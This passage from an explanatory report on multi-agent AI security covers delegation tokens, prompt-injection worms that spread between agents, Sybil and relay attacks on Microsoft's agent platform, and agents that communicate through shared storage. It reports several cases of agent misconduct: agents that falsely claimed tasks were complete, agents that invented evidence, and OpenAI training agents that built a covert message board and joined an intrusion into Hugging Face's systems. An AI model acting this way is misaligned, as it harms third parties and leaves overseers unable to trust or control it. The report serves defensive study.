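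The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has approved token exchange but not a common way to apply it to agents. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards represent delegated actors inconsistently, so companies rely on their own conventions. The draft would require every token to have separate entries for the registered software, whoever authorised the action and the agent taking it. McGuinness submitted it to the IETF as an individual in April 2026, and this version was set to expire on 1 November unless renewed.

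The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a project on identity for software and AI that addresses the same problem. According to *AI Identity*, both that project and industry guidance identify the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to companies adopting agents. The parts exist, but a service in one company has no generally accepted way to read a chain that began in another.

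### The Model Context Protocol's rules

MCP, the standard way of giving tools to a model, originally had no authentication. Its developers have since adopted OAuth 2.1, which requires PKCE. As South describes it, an agent's software obtains a token for an MCP server, and the specification recommends that a separate authorisation server make the access decisions.

These rules apply only up to the MCP server. If the server then calls GitHub or Salesforce, it needs another credential, and as of October 2025 developers mostly handled this in their own ways. An agent could therefore have a narrow, properly issued token for the MCP server while the server used a much broader one to reach the platform, which would receive only the broader token.

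MCP also made it easy for software to register itself, which helps when many agents need to connect to many servers. But South points out that open registration creates anonymous clients with no link to a responsible person or company. Under a proposed alternative, each client publishes a description of itself at a web address, and the server can fetch and check that description. This links the client to whoever controls the address, but does not identify the particular agent making a request.

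Most of these repairs assume a chain that starts with one person, but a chain on a shared platform may not. A ticket can contain a customer's complaint, a manager's decision and another agent's diagnosis, and an agent in a chat channel may take requests from people with different permissions. South reports that no popular protocol supports agents that serve a group in this way.

### What a valid chain cannot prove

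Suppose Alice's company adopts all of these repairs. The planning agent has its own identity, the search agent receives a ten-minute token, and a signed record shows that Alice authorised the planning agent, which authorised the search agent. Text planted in the contract in document 3 leads the planning agent to ask for document 4 as well. If the token covers everything that all three parties may read, the store will accept the request. The signatures are genuine, and the record correctly shows who delegated to whom, but Alice did not ask for document 4.

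A signed chain can prove that Alice gave an agent certain permissions and that the agent passed some of them on, but not that the agent was still working on Alice's task when it used them. South lists automatically checking whether an agent's actions still match its goals as an unsolved problem. Recording Alice's original request would help only if something compared each action with it. Hossen's check did this for a named app and account, but a request such as "Summarise the contract" contains no such values to compare.

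A token for document 3 alone would have blocked this mistake. It would not stop the agent from posting an accurate summary of the contract in a channel that the supplier can read, if Alice's permissions allow the agent to read the document and post there. Each request would be valid, so catching the leak would require a policy that applies to the two actions together.

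## How one message spreads from agent to agent

An agent that obeys text planted on a platform can pass it on if the agent can write where other agents read, so the attacker does not have to reach each victim separately. Researchers call messages that get agents to copy them "worms", the word for computer programs that copy themselves from machine to machine.

### What a message needs in order to spread

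A message can keep spreading if four things are true of the agents it reaches:

1. The agent reads the message.
2. It does what the message asks, which includes passing it on.
3. It has permission to write somewhere that other agents read.
4. Those agents believe it enough to act in turn.

The agents in the outage story already meet most of these conditions, and other agents may also read the remediation agent's pull requests.

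The attacker does not need access to the channels between agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the compromised agent relays the message through its normal channel, so the platform receives an ordinary post from a familiar account.

An agent that saves a message to a file and reloads that file every session may still pass the message on long after someone has deleted the original. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) finds that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems, which reverses a traditional assumption about protecting data. An agent picks up the message by reading it, yet a company may let the agent read almost anything because reading changes nothing on the platform.

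### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, *R*, which is the average number of new cases that each case causes. For agents, suppose that an affected agent sends the message to *c* others, and that each of them obeys it and passes it on with probability *p*. Then:

*R* = *c* × *p*

In most standard models, a large outbreak is impossible if *R* starts at 1 or below, according to *Characterizing the Initial Phase of Epidemic Growth on some Empirical Networks* (2017). Above 1, a large outbreak is possible but not certain, because the first few cases might infect nobody.

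The table starts with one affected agent and assumes every contact is a new agent. The last column is the average number of agents affected, including the initial one, after five rounds of forwarding.

| Situation | Contacts (*c*) | Chance per contact (*p*) | *R* | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 10 | 20% | 2 | 63 |
| At most four contacts each | 4 | 20% | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| More resistant model | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
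| More resistant model, one post in a channel with 50 readers | 50 | 5% | 2.5 | 162 |

Cutting contacts from ten to four stops the growth without making any agent harder to fool. The limit has to be on the number of readers because, as the last row shows, an agent restricted to a single post can still cause an outbreak if the post goes to a busy channel.

A limit on how often agents can send messages reduces *R* only if someone stops the affected agents in time. An agent that can send one message every 30 minutes reaches four others if an administrator stops it after two hours, but 48 if nobody notices for a day. If each contact has a 20% chance of spreading the message, *R* is 0.8 in the first case and 9.6 in the second.

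According to *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a message tends to spread exponentially if each affected agent interacts with more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance that one interaction passes the message on. At Claude Fable 5.1's benchmark rate of 0.1%, that would be more than a thousand agents, though an attacker who adapts might need far fewer.

### Early laboratory worms

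Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi named their worm Morris II after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. Their original abstract, quoted in Schneier's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, calls it the first worm designed to target systems of generative AI applications. Morris II exploited email assistants that automatically store incoming messages and retrieve them when drafting new ones. An assistant could store a poisoned email and later copy it into a draft, which would carry it to the next recipient along with sensitive details from the victim's mail.

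*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the tests, which used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five emails from an affected assistant compromised a new one. Over a chain of 20 hops, the worm's success rate stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tests ran in a controlled setting, not on public email.

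If the worm succeeded against one in five vulnerable assistants it reached, each affected assistant would have to email more than five people with such assistants for the worm to grow. If only a tenth of its contacts had one, it would have to email more than 50 people.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied teams of cooperating agents and found that malicious prompts copied themselves from agent to agent, even when the agents did not share all their messages with each other. They proposed labelling messages that come from other agents, which significantly reduced the spread when combined with existing safeguards.

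Two studies from early 2026 used more realistic systems. *AgentWorm* (2026), which Microsoft Research calls ClawWorm, demonstrated spread over several hops among agents running on OpenClaw, a widely used personal assistant. The updated Morris II tests had already covered 20 hops, although *AgentWorm* describes earlier attacks as limited to one. It also says those attacks end once the poisoned text drops out of the assistant's retrieved material. Its own attack does differ in this respect, because the message persisted in the agents it reached.

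In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks making friendly and hostile requests to agents that had memory, email, and accounts on the chat service Discord, and could run commands on a computer. The eleven case studies include agents obeying people who did not own them and unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the system's state showed it had not. The study was exploratory, so it shows that these failures occur but not how often.

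### Whether agents trust their peers too much

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that refuses a harmful command from a user will accept it from another agent. The team built three small systems and tried 18 models in each. The attacker always tried to get an agent to install malware on the computer it ran on.

| How the command reached the model | Models that ran it |
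|---|---|
| Directly from a user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| In a document the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| From another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

In the third system, one agent interacted with the user and read outside documents. It retrieved the planted command and passed it to a second agent, which ran it. The second agent never interacted with the user and got all its information about the task from the first.

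Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat peer agents as inherently trustworthy, but few of the models had refused anything before. One resisted the user's command and three resisted the document, so at most four models changed their behaviour when the command came from a peer.

The setup also changed more than the sender, because the second agent's job was to carry out requests from the first, as a worker agent's usually is. It may therefore have obeyed because of its role more than because of any special trust in other AI systems. This makes little difference to an attacker, since companies routinely give agents such roles. It matters for the remedy, though, because a company can change a role by deciding which requests a worker should accept and from whom. The models also date from July 2025 or earlier.

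### Microsoft Research's platform of more than 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (30 April 2026) reports attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a human principal. A timer woke the agents every few minutes, so they could act without waiting for a request. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several GPT-5-class models, and had different instructions and memories.

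The agents could post in a public forum, send direct messages, schedule meetings, pay each other from a wallet and trade in a marketplace. They also commented and voted on each other's posts, and the votes gave each agent a reputation score. Agents with low scores lost access to some tools. The platform limited tool use and made agents wait 30 minutes between posts. By the time of the attacks, the agents had weeks of conversation history with each other.

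In the first attack, the researchers sent one message to one agent and then did nothing more. They framed the message as a game and asked the agent to share its principal's private wallet data and pass the instructions on. Each of the six agents in the test group disclosed its principal's data, chose another agent from the directory and forwarded the message.

After six hops, the message returned to the first agent and kept going. It circulated for more than twelve minutes and stopped only when the agents reached their action limits. By then it had triggered more than 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the victims' principals, and it may have kept the agents from other work.

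Each agent forwarded the message to one other, so *R* was about 1. This kept the message moving, but each round would have affected more agents than the last only if agents had forwarded it more widely. The message went round so quickly that the 30-minute wait evidently did not apply to direct messages.

### Borrowed reputation

In the second attack, the researchers manipulated an agent with a good reputation into posting a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously. They then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and comment on it, all without posting from the attacker's own account.

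The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that had posted the claim wrote 108 of them, and the other 41 averaged between four and five each. Some agents invented supporting evidence, for example that the target had tried to find out what access it could get. One agent that criticised the thread received more downvotes than upvotes.

More comments made the post more visible, which brought in more agents and more invented evidence. The post put the first agent's reputation at stake, although its principal had neither written nor approved it, and nothing in the activity pointed to the attacker. Microsoft Research does not report how many of the 42 agents the attacker had nudged, so the share that joined in unprompted is unknown.

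### False consensus

The third attack exploited the checks a cautious agent might make with others before acting on a claim. The researchers registered three accounts with official-sounding names and used each one to contact the same agent about a nonexistent audit. Each message named the other two account holders as people who could confirm the audit, so the agent's attempts to check led back to the attacker. Security engineers call this a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as several.

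Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had been talking to, a summary of each conversation, and message times and counts. Another worked through a checklist and disclosed its earlier interactions. A third added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, where it could affect everything the agent did afterwards.

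Agreement is good evidence only if the sources are independent. If three independent sources are each wrong one time in ten, all three will be wrong together one time in a thousand. But if one person controls all three, they will all be wrong whenever that person is mistaken or lying. Registration on the platform did not show whether two accounts had the same owner, so the agents could not tell from the number of confirmations whether they were independent. Some agents still refused, reasoning that agreement among several accounts did not prove anything.

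### Hidden origin

The fourth attack used an agent as an unwitting go-between. To get private information that a principal had entrusted to one agent, the attacker gave a second agent the made-up job of helping the first one settle in and asked it to collect the information. The second agent wrote its own friendlier version of the request and expanded it into a questionnaire.

Over five messages, the first agent disclosed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, and the go-between passed them to the attacker. The first agent had no sign that the attacker was involved. A filter for copies of the attacker's text would have detected nothing, because the go-between had rewritten it.

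Elsewhere on the platform, agents gave the attacker summaries of other agents' private messages. Some also forwarded fake security alerts to their own principals, so the attack reached people the attacker had never contacted. Microsoft Research argues that tracing such a chain requires a view of the whole network, because each agent sees only its own messages. The platform's operator could have that view if it recorded who sent what to whom.

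### Agents that warned each other

A few agents began to behave defensively without specific instructions. One, instructed only to protect its principal's private data, started posting frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later used the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and new agents picked up the norm before encountering any attack.

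This is encouraging, but the warnings spread the same way as the false claim, through agents believing a popular post. The false claim was itself a security warning, so a platform that relies on agents to warn each other also needs a way to check the warnings. Microsoft Research doesn't give success rates from before and after the manifesto, so the size of its effect is unknown.

### What the Microsoft test can support

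Microsoft Research states that none of its findings can be reproduced by testing agents in isolation. That is convincing for the pile-on, which needed dozens of agents reacting to each other, but less so for the relayed message. A tester could send a single agent a request for its principal's wallet data and see whether it complies. An agent that refused would have stopped the relay.

The findings are case studies, and the propagation test involved only six agents. Microsoft Research does not report how often the attacks succeeded over repeated attempts or which attacks worked on which models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were also already old in April 2026. More recent models may trust other agents less, as GPT-6 Astra's results in OpenAI's message-board test suggest.

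However, the agents had real histories and reputations, unlike agents in most laboratory tests. The test is good evidence that these attacks can work on a functioning platform, but weak evidence of how often they would succeed.

### How far messages spread among newer models

Papadopoulos and colleagues provide the rates that Microsoft's case studies lack. They had a model rewrite messages over many rounds and kept the versions that spread best. In one setting, two agents briefly exchanged messages, then lost everything except their files before one of them met a new agent.

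The message spread more often when an agent copied it into the file holding its standing instructions. Those agents affected the next agent 55% of the time. The rate was 17% for agents that stored the message in another file, mainly because they failed to pass it on in the next session. By the 1/*p* rule, each agent would need about two contacts for the message to keep spreading in the first case and about six in the second.

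Harmful messages spread less readily than harmless ones, and some models resisted almost completely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on even a message already in its own instructions and warned the other agent about it. General ability did not reliably predict resistance, as GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Agents with tasks to do were less likely to spread a message, mostly because the work distracted them.

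The most effective defence was adding a short warning about self-spreading messages to the agents' instructions. It stopped nearly all spread, even when the researchers evolved new messages to get past it. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the affected one to remove the message from its files. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) gives more cause for concern. The assistants belonged to different people and never communicated directly. Their users asked them to read and write ordinary files, such as reports and handover notes, and then shared the files with each other. Each run began with one planted file in groups of 3 to 12 assistants, and with three in groups of 30.

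| Model | Assistants affected in small groups | Chance of adopting the message after reading an affected file | Assistants affected in groups of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 69% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 76% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 94% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 90–100% |

In the larger groups, *R* was between 1.3 and 2.1 early on and fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out. The spread was limited mainly by how often unaffected assistants encountered the message. Depending on the model, only 18% to 55% of the files they read carried it, but an assistant that read one of those files usually adopted the message.

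The spread was uneven, which the averages don't show. Just over half of the affected assistants affected no others, while the fifth that spread the message most caused 69% of the spread. In one run, a single document led directly or indirectly to 22 of the 30 infections. Screening widely shared files first could therefore prevent a lot of spread with little effort. Clearing an assistant's memory would not be enough, because the assistant could pick up the message again from a file still in circulation.

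The two studies got different results partly because the second gave the attacker more help. In its main tests, assistants could send files to an outside service run by the attacker, which restored the message whenever an assistant had garbled it. The second study also tuned the message for each model, which took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. Tuning for Grok 4.6 stopped after 571 jobs because of the cost, by which point about a fifth of runs had reached a second hop. Some of the attacker's goals were harmless, such as a preference for a soft drink, and a model has less reason to refuse these than a request to run unknown software.

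Two simple defenses would have interfered with the attack, but the assistant software in the tests used neither by default. A standard classifier that looked for instructions from someone other than the user flagged every affected memory from the main attack, along with 4 of 24 harmless ones. Blocking unapproved outside services would have stopped the attacker's service from repairing the message.

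*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) also found that four architectural defences around the model together cut the success rate of injected instructions from 31.2% to 4.2% in a system of six agents. If *R* fell in the same proportion, an *R* of 2 would drop to about 0.27 and the outbreak would die out. This is only a rough guide, because the study measured successful injections, not onward spread.

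### Spread in ordinary use

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, had found self-replicating prompt injections. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied the injections into their own emails and files, but that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls.

CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese report on the same disclosure, reports that OpenAI found the attacks in June while training GPT-5.6 to resist injections. In the email and file tests, the vulnerable model was based on GPT-5.4-mini. In a third test, GPT-5.5 followed a trail of planted Slack messages away from its user's task and then forwarded the attack. OpenAI has now made self-replication one of its automated attacker's goals, so that future models encounter such messages in training.

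Researchers have demonstrated similar flaws in two products that people were using, but neither case was an outbreak. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's connections to other services that let an attack spread like a worm. The security company Radware discovered it, and OpenAI patched it on 16 December 2025. In July, Willison (2026) described Håkon Måløy's finding that Copilot for Word could copy hidden instructions from a source document into a new one, and that the new document could then affect others.

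Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is probably the best place to look for a real outbreak. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts there within 72 hours that contained injections aimed at AI readers. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading messages on the site, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. Their usual method of spreading messages failed when they tried it through posts on a local imitation of the site. The agents were more suspicious of social media posts, unrelated posts distracted them, and their reposts diluted the message too much to affect other agents.

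TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that agents have also used a shared page to communicate without an attacker being involved. But as of late September 2026, OpenAI knew of no real incident involving its self-replicating injections. Outsiders might have trouble seeing an outbreak on a company's internal platform, and the company itself could miss it if agents reworded the message as they passed it on.

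## Shared storage that becomes an unplanned message channel

Agents can also pass information to each other through storage that a company set up for another purpose, such as a cache, a scratch folder or a memory service. The storage becomes a channel once one agent can read what another has written there. Unlike a worm, which needs someone to plant the first message, this requires no attacker.

### Planned, incidental and hidden channels

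Channels between agents differ in what the designers and the agents intended:

- A planned channel is one the designers set up for communication, such as the incident channel in the outage story.
- An incidental channel is a service provided for something else that happens to let one agent see what another has done.
- A deliberately hidden channel carries messages that agents disguise as innocent output so that an observer will not notice them.

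Agents need some skill to communicate through hidden channels. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem et al., 2026) reports that a study of 2024 models found only a limited ability to conceal messages this way, though this ability rose with general capability. An incidental channel requires no concealment, and agents that discover one may start using it on purpose.

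*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the everyday example of an agent that helps a research group and saves useful methods in shared notes. Some of those notes draw on one scientist's crystallography experiments. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the notes and reveals the scientist's unpublished work. The agent saves whatever improves its performance and cannot tell what is sensitive.

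*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with invented users in which similar leaks came from a pooled memory, where a search could return another user's entries. Giving each user a separate store blocked the leak, as did filtering entries by owner or checking the owner of each search result. Any of these rules would be too strict for the research group if it also wanted the agent to pass on good methods, so someone would have to decide which notes to share with everyone.

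### The Tampere University experiment

In those examples, one agent serves several people. In October and early November 2026, Abrahamsson and colleagues at Tampere University in Finland tested whether separate agents would use each other's work if nobody told them that other agents existed.

Each run had four agents using the same model. Each agent received a short arithmetic task and access to a store of named entries. The prompt described the store as attached to the agent's workspace and useful for saving intermediate work, but all four agents shared it. No prompt mentioned other agents or collaboration, and the entries did not show who had written them. Each agent had at most 20 steps. At each step, it could list the names in the store, read an entry, write one or submit its answer.

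Two of the four agents each had half of a computation. In one version, each had a six-digit number that the other lacked, and the answer was the product of the two numbers' digit sums. The other two agents had problems they could solve alone, so the store usually held entries unrelated to the pair.

### One run, step by step

In a run with GPT-6 Astra on 31 October, one agent in the pair had the number 861298, whose digits add up to 34. Its partner had 659838, whose digits add up to 39. The correct answer for both was 34 × 39 = 1,326.

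1. All four agents listed the store and found it empty.
2. Each agent saved its own result. The pair used the symbols in their tasks, `C_B` for 34 and `C_A` for 39. The other two agents both chose the name `eighth_term`, so one agent's 77 replaced the other's 52.
3. The pair listed the store again and saw three names.
4. Each read its partner's entry.
5. Each listed the store one last time and then submitted 1,326.

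The run took just under three minutes. Meanwhile, the agent whose 52 had disappeared read the entry and found 77. It noted that the cached value was wrong and submitted 52, which was correct.

The wording of the tasks helped agents find each other's entries. Both tasks in the pair mentioned `C_A` and `C_B`, so an agent that lacked one of them knew what to look for. In the original lab, 396 of the 615 times an agent read another's entry, it used a name from the tasks. Agents that had to invent their own names might find each other's work less often, but real projects also have many shared names, such as file names and ticket numbers.

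### Results for nine models

The researchers ran each model at least 50 times in the main study. They excluded runs in which one of the pair failed, mostly because the software could not interpret its replies. The last column comes from a second researcher's version of the experiment, which used the same prompts.

| Model | One of the pair saved an entry | An agent read another's entry | Both of the pair answered correctly | An agent read another's entry (second version) |
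|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 | Too few valid runs |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34 of 49 | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 | 7 of 28 |
| GPT-5-nano | 49 of 49 | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 50 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 96 | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 | 4 of 47 |
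| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Model size did not reliably predict whether agents read each other's entries. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did so in every valid run, while agents using the larger Claude Sonnet 5 almost never did. The models differed mainly in whether they saved anything. In 501 valid runs across both versions, an agent saw another agent's entry in a list, and in 493 of those runs an agent went on to read another's entry.

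A low score therefore doesn't mean that a model avoids other agents' data. In another test, the researchers put each partner's half in the store before the run. All four models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, found and used it nearly every time. A company that chose Gemini 3.7 Flash because it never saved anything in the original lab would lose that protection as soon as a different model, or ordinary software, wrote to the same store.

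### A private store and a missing instruction

On 3 and 4 November, both labs ran more tests to find out what made the difference. In one, each agent had a private store that looked exactly like the shared one. In another, the researchers took an instruction that all the agents had received and removed the part that said "check your workspace again before submitting", leaving only the part about continuing to work through obstacles.

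The table shows the results for GPT-6 Astra, with 50 runs per lab in each row.

| Store and instruction | Runs in which an agent read another's entry (original, second) | Runs in which both of the pair were correct (original, second) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, told to check again | 50, 50 | 49, 47 |
| Shared, not told to check again | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Private, told to check again | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The zeros for the private store are unsurprising, since neither agent could calculate its partner's half. In the digit-sum version, an agent that guessed the most likely sum would be right about 6% of the time, so both agents would guess correctly in about one run in 300. The test is still useful because it rules out other leaks, such as one caused by a fault in the software that ran the agents. The agents with private stores also kept looking, and in the original lab they used the store 6.2 times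 each on average, compared with 5.0 when it was shared.

Omitting the instruction to check the store again had a more surprising effect, which the timing explains. Every agent looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, and its partner usually saved something one step later. When told to check again, 99 of 100 agents in the original lab and 97 of 100 in the second listed the store after their partner had written to it, and all of those agents read the entry. Without the instruction, no agent listed the store again. GPT-6 Astra also saved its own half less often, in 28 and 23 of 50 runs instead of all 50.

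A developer might easily add such an instruction to make an agent more careful, without expecting it to affect communication. But removing it would be a poor defence. With GPT-5.4-mini, doing so cut cross-agent reading from 33 to 11 of 50 runs in the original lab but had no clear effect in the second lab.

### How independent the replication was

The second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description, without access to the original software or results. Before comparing findings, each side sent the other a digital fingerprint of its files, which would reveal any later change.

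With the original prompts, the results mostly agreed with the original lab's, but GPT-5.4-mini read other agents' entries 28 percentage points less often. GPT-5.4 lost 49 of 50 runs because it kept sending several commands at once. It had never done this in the original lab, which accessed the model through a different service.

The second researcher's first wording told each agent that the other value was not given and let it choose names for its entries. GPT-6 Astra still read another agent's entry in 41 of 50 runs, but both agents in the pair were correct in only 13. Other models' rates fell further. Some of the drop came from the new software rather than the wording. The software rejected replies with any text before the command, which left Claude Haiku 4.5 with no valid runs.

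Both researchers belonged to the same group, and the lead author had written the original prompts. The lead author had also seen some early figures from the second lab before producing most of the original lab's data. The tests of the private store and the shorter instruction are stronger evidence because both labs fixed their plans before running those tests. The setting is very simple, with four copies of one model doing arithmetic, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in a company.

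### Whether reading an entry counts as communication

Abrahamsson and colleagues use a distinction that Lowe and colleagues drew in 2019 between "positive signalling", where a message carries information about its sender, and "positive listening", where a message changes what its receiver does. Either can be absent. In the example run, the 77 carried information about another agent's task, but the agent that read it ignored it. The 34 and 39 changed both partners' answers.

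The experiment gives good evidence that the agents used what they read in each other's entries. The pair stopped succeeding when the researchers made the store private, and nearly always succeeded when the partner's half was already in the store. Counting how often the agents read each other's entries could not have shown that they used them.

The study by Abrahamsson and colleagues gives no good evidence that agents wrote for a reader. GPT-6 Astra saved its half in all 50 runs whether the store was shared or private, which they count against the idea. But that comparison is weak, because the agents had identical prompts and could not tell which kind of store they had, so an agent hoping for a reader would have written in both. Their search of the agents' written reasoning is more informative. Of 381 paired agents that read another's entry in the original lab, only 21 mentioned another worker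 or process, and none of those ran on GPT-6 Astra. Written reasoning can leave things out, but these agents seem to have been keeping notes and looking up a missing value.

The pair still communicated, because communication as defined here does not depend on intent. The agent that dismissed the 77 read the entry but never acted on it, so it did not communicate in this sense.

Accidental reading can also do harm. In the second researcher's first version, GPT-5-nano often saved its work under names such as `calc` or `temp`. Of its 76 reads of other agents' entries, 61 happened when it tried to read back its own work after another agent had reused the name. An agent that trusted such a value would be using the wrong number.

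An agent's intent makes little difference to whether information leaks, but it affects what happens after a company closes the channel. An agent that only keeps notes for itself can use a private folder just as well, while one that wants to reach other agents may look for another route, as happened at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's package store

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of these sandboxes had no internet access, but the agents in them still needed to install software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI let the agents download software from Artifactory, a package store run on its own systems.

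OpenAI intended most of these agents to work in isolation, yet many used the same credential for the same Artifactory store. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate. So before any agent had tried to communicate, one could notice that others were installing packages.

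On 12 May 2026, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in shared storage asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Other agents began to discover such notes the next day, and over time the notes became a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents built the board with a shared credential, without exploiting any flaw.

OpenAI later found other cases in training that began much like the Tampere runs. An agent left a note in shared infrastructure, often as a reminder to itself, and another agent found it. At OpenAI, though, some agents then concluded that others were present and began writing to them. The company believes this behavior came from training its models to work in teams using an official collaboration tool. Training then reinforced improvising a channel when the tool was unavailable.

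The largest board appeared on 8 July, during tests of the models' cybersecurity skills. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never used it. About 700 of the agents that did joined an attack on Hugging Face that reached its production systems and exposed credentials and a limited amount of private data.

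The agents had an unusually strong reason to seek help, because the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join. Some agents found the board, judged the activity unethical and left.

### Who noticed, and when

People at OpenAI encountered signs of the board several times before the company understood its importance:

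| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and also saw forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a test that was using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents made the store unavailable | OpenAI shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which also erased the board |
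| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected the agents to the intrusion |

OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. In its first statement, OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face's team had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before the two companies made contact.

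Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI cleared the original board without detecting it. That matches what the leaders of the July response knew, but staff had identified the board eight days before the shutdown. Part of the problem was that nobody connected what different teams had seen. A report of agents leaving notes in a package store may have looked like an oddity, and on-call security staff were probably more used to looking for intruders.

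OpenAI's repair removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the known weaknesses, but the agents still shared a store. Tests resumed on 7 July, and a new board appeared the next day. According to Wijk and colleagues, using it required only the minimal access that agents needed to install packages.

The account of May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the outside researchers to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the starting date as 26 June, but nearly all the records they reviewed were from 7 July or later. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, so their counts are estimates. They work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as employees or contractors, and OpenAI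 did not pay them for the work.

Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have done this. Anderson describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories. Some used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. A company can replace its own package store, but it can't keep all the users of a public code host separate, so it would have to restrict what its agents can write there.

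### What the test setting implies for ordinary use

OpenAI ran the July tests with fewer safeguards than its products have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The agents lacked the usual system prompts, the filters for dangerous requests, and the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI also did not monitor the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and never intended to release.

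When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary experiments. The company also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, it improved that monitoring with this incident in mind, so a different kind of incident might be harder to catch.

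An ordinary company should therefore not expect its agents to behave like those in July. But neither figure shows how often agents with normal safeguards would read each other's notes. The products' safeguards target dangerous actions, and saving a half-finished result in a cache does not appear dangerous. The Tampere agents ran on commercially available models, and nothing indicated to them that they were doing anything wrong. For most companies, the more likely problem is an agent that picks up another customer's data or an outdated number without anyone noticing.

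### Separating agents and recording who wrote what

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents ran, and announced further changes in August. It is putting risky work in more isolated sandboxes with tighter network limits, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services those sandboxes can still reach. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

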